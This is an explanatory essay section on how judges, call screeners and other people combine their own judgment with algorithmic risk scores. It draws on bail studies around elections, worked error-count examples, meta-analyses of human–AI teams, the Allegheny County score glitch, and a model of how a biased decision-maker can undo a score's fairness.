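An election tests a judge's motives better than an interview does, because it exposes her to more public pressure without giving her new information about defendants. Angelova and colleagues used elections this way in their 2024 study of bail judges, which covered 38,953 cases heard by 55 judges from November 2016 to July 2019. They compared the 17 judges who were up for re-election in 2017 with the other 38 in each quarter before and after the vote, so anything that affected all the judges alike would cancel out.

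The tool recommended detention in 20% of cases, and judges released 67% of those defendants before their cases ended. Judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow these recommendations just before the election, but their decisions returned to normal soon after it. This reversal suggests that they were protecting themselves rather than learning from the score, because if they had come to see high-scoring defendants as more dangerous, they should have kept detaining them after the vote.

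It is less clear that the recommendation itself provided the protection. Judges can become harsher before elections even without a score. Prison Legal News' *Elected Judges More Punitive Just Before Elections* describes a study of 1990s sentences that found trial judges imposed longer terms as re-election approached. A bail judge who wanted to look tough would probably start with defendants with long records, who mostly have high scores. Separating the two explanations would require knowing whether the difference in detention between people just above and just below the tool's cutoff grew before the election.

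Recommendations may have given Kentucky's judges cover for leniency, as Albright suggested, but a recommendation to detain gives a judge a reason for caution. If the judge releases the defendant anyway and he then commits a violent crime, an election opponent could cite the ignored warning.

Misconduct changed little around the election, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of public scrutiny doesn't make judges use algorithms more effectively. But the result is weak evidence about whether the additional detentions were good choices. If judges released 10 percentage points fewer of the people recommended for detention, that would affect only 2 of every 100 defendants. If one in four of those affected would have gotten into trouble, misconduct would fall by 0.5 per 100 defendants. The 17 judges together heard about 900 cases each quarter, so chance alone could move their quarterly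 misconduct rate by about 2 percentage points in either direction.

Following the score more closely would not necessarily have helped, even though most judges in the mid-Atlantic city chose less accurately than it did. The comparison between judges and the score held the release rate fixed, so a judge who detained more high-scoring people would also have had to release more low-scoring ones. Before an election, judges had a reason to make only the first change, because releasing more low-scoring people would have exposed them to more blame, even where the tool recommended release.

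## When a person with a score can beat the score alone

A judge who copies the score will predict exactly as well as it does. To do better, she must depart from it in the right cases, which requires information that helps predict the outcome and isn't already in the score. She also has to know when that information outweighs the score, and she must not double-count facts the score already includes.

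### One judge and 200 defendants

Suppose 100 defendants have scores that imply a 40% chance of getting into trouble if released, and another 100 have scores that imply a 10% chance. The scores are right on average, so 50 of the 200 would get into trouble if released. A rule that detains only people with a chance above 50% releases everyone and makes 50 errors, all false negatives.

In court, the judge hears that 20 of the people with 40% scores are about to move to another state. This is useful private information, because 14 of the 20 would get into trouble. If she detains those 20 and follows the score for everyone else, she prevents 14 false negatives and makes 6 false positives, so errors fall to 42. The other rows show how she could waste the opportunity:

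| Whom the judge detains | False negatives prevented | False positives made | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the score alone) | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 20 people with 40% scores who are about to move | 14 | 6 | 42 |
| 20 people with 40% scores who have no telephone | 8 | 12 | 54 |
| Everyone about to move, including 20 people with 10% scores | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| The 20 movers with 40% scores, plus 20 people with long records | 21 | 19 | 48 |

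In this example, having no telephone adds nothing to the score's prediction. Of the 20 people without one, 8 would get into trouble, which is the 40% their scores predict. Detaining all 20 would be wrong for 12 of them, while releasing them would be wrong for 8, so detaining them adds four errors.

Moving away raises a person's risk, but not always enough to change the right decision. People with 10% scores rise to 30%, which is still low enough to release them. A judge who detains everyone about to move gives a useful fact too much weight against a low score. She would make the same decisions if she had never seen the scores and couldn't tell the two groups apart, so she also makes 50 errors when she decides alone. The judge who makes 42 errors does better than both the judge alone and the score alone, so she achieves complementarity.

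The people with long records have 40% scores because of those records. If the judge reads about their convictions and raises her estimate of their risk further, she detains 20 people of whom only 7 would get into trouble. She loses most of what she gained, making 48 errors compared with 50 for the score alone.

Real decision-makers have failed in all three ways. Green and Chen's participants knew almost nothing that the score did not use, and they seemed to count prior convictions twice. The less accurate judges in the mid-Atlantic city reacted to out-of-state addresses, which predict little. Useful extra facts may also be rarer than overrides. According to Angelova and colleagues, pretrial officers in that city noted an additional risk factor in about 10% of cases, while judges overrode the recommendation in 18%. Judges therefore overrode it without any such note in at least 8% of cases.

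The hardest part of beating the score is probably knowing when to depart from it, because bail judges get so little feedback. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear sign that seeing the printout made the commissioner better at choosing which recommendations to override. They also searched for a rule that would tell him when to follow the recommendation and when to use his own judgment, but the best one was guaranteed to prevent only about 0.4 errors per 100 cases.

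A judge may know the right fact and weigh it correctly but still not act on it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* presents a model in which people treat a recommendation as the default and are reluctant to depart from it, as a judge might be with a high-risk assessment. In the invented case, such a judge might release the 20 movers even though she correctly expects most of them to get into trouble.

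### Experiments in other fields

Researchers have tested people with and without algorithms on many tasks besides forecasting crime. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured the person alone, the AI system alone and the two together. To put the resulting 370 comparisons on a common scale, they divided each difference in performance by the spread of results among participants. If people's accuracy typically varied by 10 percentage points, an effect of −0.23 on this scale would mean doing 2.3 points worse.

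| Combination of person and AI, compared with | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, people performed better with the AI than without it, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Green and Chen found the same pattern with risk scores. In decision tasks, people chose among fixed options, as a judge does when deciding bail. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

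It mattered even more who was better at the task to begin with. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 on average. When the AI alone was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks, with these shares of correct answers:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
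|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Another possible explanation is that people who can barely spot a fake review have nothing to add, so even knowing exactly when to trust themselves wouldn't help. Either way, the laypeople who forecast pretrial misconduct were in the same position as the people who judged hotel reviews. It is less clear whether judges are, because they have more private information.

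The averages are a poor guide to any one court because they cover very different experiments, and almost all the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance. The combination's advantage over the person alone may also be inflated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers had more often published studies with a favourable result. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of person or algorithm alone. But that comparison slightly understates the combination's performance, because whichever of the two did better in an experiment probably also benefited more from chance.

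A newer analysis reached the same conclusion for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) reported on 1,955 effects from 420 papers, which AI agents had found, read and coded with little human help. People working with AI did better than people alone, with an average effect of +0.53. Only 171 of the effects could be compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, and on that comparison the combination did worse, with an average effect of −0.35. The analysis excludes simple predictive models, so it provides no direct evidence about risk scores like the PSA. But it shares hardly any studies with the earlier analysis and covers much more capable systems, so the similar result suggests that better AI does not by itself make people better at combining its answers with their own.

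Combinations did better in the newer analysis when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of this kind, but only three of its experiments had assigned the parts in advance. In court, the score and the judge normally forecast the same thing, and the judge then has to reconcile the two forecasts. A court could instead leave the forecast to the score and ask the judge only about facts the score omits. None of the bail studies tested this, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

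Combining human and algorithmic forecasts can also improve accuracy when nobody knows which scores to override. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because people and AI systems made different mistakes that cancelled out. This method needs several independent opinions on each case, but a bail judge usually decides alone after seeing the score.

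Research on professionals who have the final say over a recommendation gives mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which hiring managers who often overrode an algorithm hired worse employees. In another, patients who were doctors or doctors' close relatives departed from medication guidelines more often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more.

### Call screeners who were shown the wrong score

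The clearest case of people improving on a score by overriding it comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, screeners have seen a score from 1 to 20, computed from public records, that estimates the risk of a later report or of the child's removal from home. If the score for removal is 18 or higher, a screener needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

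The county later discovered that its software had been retrieving some records incorrectly, often returning a zero where there should have been a history. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen and the decisions they had made.

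Screeners used more than the displayed score to decide which cases to investigate. Among cases displayed as 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the one displayed and about 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations mostly supported these choices. The county offered the family services in more than half of the investigated cases whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

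Screeners were not as good at spotting scores that were too high. They corrected these mainly at the top of the scale, where they investigated 66% of all cases that displayed the supervisor requirement but 57% of those that displayed it by mistake.

Vaccaro and Waldo's online participants had moved a long way towards altered COMPAS scores, so the screeners' performance needs explaining. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that screeners heard the call and could look up the original records, which were still correct. Many had also learned the job before there was a score. They met all the conditions for beating the score, and the glitch made it unusually easy to have information the score lacked. A judge who gives extra weight to a prior conviction is usually counting it twice, but a screener who gave weight to a family's history was often adding information, because the software had replaced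 that history with a zero.

The study is therefore good evidence that people can catch a malfunction, but weaker evidence that they can improve on a score that works as intended. It also measures success by whether the county offered services, which reflects another official's decision rather than what happened to the child. As with bail, nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the cases screeners turned away.

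Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova reanalysed the records in a later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, allowing for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. They warn that the glitch did not affect cases at random. Among cases with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was right. If screeners had only corrected the error, the odds would have been equal. The affected cases were probably more serious than even their correct scores indicated, so some of the screeners' apparent skill in spotting errors may have been a response to alarming calls.

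The tool also seems to have improved the screeners' decisions overall. After they started using it, they investigated 57% of cases, down from 63%, and the share of investigations that led to services or to reopening an earlier case rose from 25% to 33%. Other changes over the same period could have contributed.

Racial disparities in who was investigated did not change after the county began using the tool, and they were much smaller than they would have been if the county had followed the score alone. In this case, the people who made the final decisions corrected errors and also made the results more equal.

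### How a person can undo the fairness of a score

A person with a score can also do worse than the score alone. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show that a score that treats two groups identically may not reduce disparity when a biased person uses it.

Suppose a judge believes that among people with a certain record, men have a 50% chance of getting into trouble and women 30%. The true figures are 42% and 38%. A score that ignores sex gives everyone with that record 40%, so if a court applied it automatically, there would be no gap between men and women. But the judge already expected an average of 40%, so the score gives her no reason to change her estimates, and the 20-point gap between them remains.

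Now suppose the score does use sex and gives 42% for men and 38% for women. If she puts half her weight on it, she moves to 46% and 34%, and the gap falls to 12 points. In the simplest version of the model, the rule is:

gap after seeing the score = (1 − w) × gap she expected + w × true gap

Here w is the weight she gives the score. It grows with the number of past cases the score is based on and with her uncertainty about her own beliefs. With w = 0.5, the gap is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 4, or 12 points. Including sex in the score raises the gap from 0 to 4 points if a court applies the score automatically, but lowers it from 20 to 12 if this judge decides. Including sex also makes her forecasts more accurate, so she doesn't have to choose between accuracy and a smaller gap.

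The result depends on the judge being mistaken about risk but willing to learn. Correct figures won't help if she is harsher on men because she dislikes them. If she underestimates the true difference in risk between men and women, figures for each sex will widen the gap in how she treats them. Gillis and colleagues add that there may be other reasons to keep traits like sex out of a score, and they do not propose that courts start using race.

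They tested the idea with 1,241 online participants, who guessed how well people had done on a short maths test. Participants saw each person's age, sex and education, along with the average result of similar people. For some participants, that average combined men and women, and for others it covered only people of the same sex as the person being judged. The women had done better on the test, but participants who saw combined averages rated them lower than the men overall. This difference disappeared when participants saw separate averages.

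That fits the model, but the participants' mistake differed from the invented judge's simple prejudice. When Gillis and colleagues compared men and women of the same age and education, participants with combined averages rated them about equally. The overall gap arose because participants misjudged how education relates to test results among women, who were less likely to have a degree. Gillis and colleagues call these results preliminary in the 2023 version of the paper. Even so, the model alone shows that testing only the score for fairness, as many audits do, can't establish whether people will make fair decisions with it.

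### How the two court studies can both be right

A person who is worse than a score at ranking defendants can still make fewer errors than a rule built on that score. This is one way to reconcile the results from the mid-Atlantic city and Dane County. In the city, about 90% of judges chose less accurately than the score, while in Dane County the tool's rule was not clearly better than the judge.

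Take 100 invented arrestees, of whom 25 would be arrested again if released, and treat everyone given money bail as detained. The tool's rule sets bail for 30 of them and catches 12 of the 25. The judge sets bail for only 15 and catches 6. The last row keeps the tool's ranking but raises its cutoff so that it also sets bail for 15:

| | Bail set | Caught | False positives | False negatives | Total errors | New arrests among those released |
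|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's rule | 30 | 12 | 18 | 13 | 31 | 18.6% |
| Judge | 15 | 6 | 9 | 19 | 28 | 22.4% |
| Tool held to 15 | 15 | 8 | 7 | 17 | 24 | 20.0% |

The judge makes three fewer errors than the tool's rule, so she would do better in a study like the one in Dane County. But using the score to set bail as often as she does would detain two more of the people who would be arrested and two fewer of those who would not. She would therefore do worse than the score in a study like the one in the mid-Atlantic city. Both results would be correct, because the rule sets bail too often for the risk these people pose, but the score behind it ranks them better than she does.

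Her lead over the tool's rule also depends on how the errors are weighted. The rule does better than she does if a needless detention counts less than two-thirds as much as a missed arrest. When the tool is limited to 15, it does better than she does under any weighting because it makes fewer errors of both kinds.

The example shows only that the findings are compatible. It doesn't prove that this is why they differ, since the studies also differ in other ways:

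| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | 62 judges | Almost always one commissioner |
| Tool | A local instrument | The PSA, with a local rule |
| Decision studied | Release or detention | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Main outcome | Missed court or a new arrest | A new arrest |
| What the decision-maker learned | Usually only a written report before the hearing | The police account, both lawyers and the defendant in person |
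| Outcomes nobody saw | Estimated from differences between judges | Bounded by the best and worst possibilities |

The Dane County commissioner learned more about each defendant, so he may have had more useful private information. He may also have been better at forecasting than most judges, as perhaps six of the 62 in the city were. The PSA also separated risky from safe defendants poorly in Dane County, which would have made it easier to beat. If any of these is the main reason he beat the PSA, he might still do better than it when both set cash bail equally often.

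Researchers could check this with the existing records by applying the method of Ben-Michael and colleagues to a rule with a cutoff high enough to set cash bail no more often than the commissioner did. Their published article does not evaluate such a rule. The method tends to produce tighter limits when the rule and the judge mostly agree.
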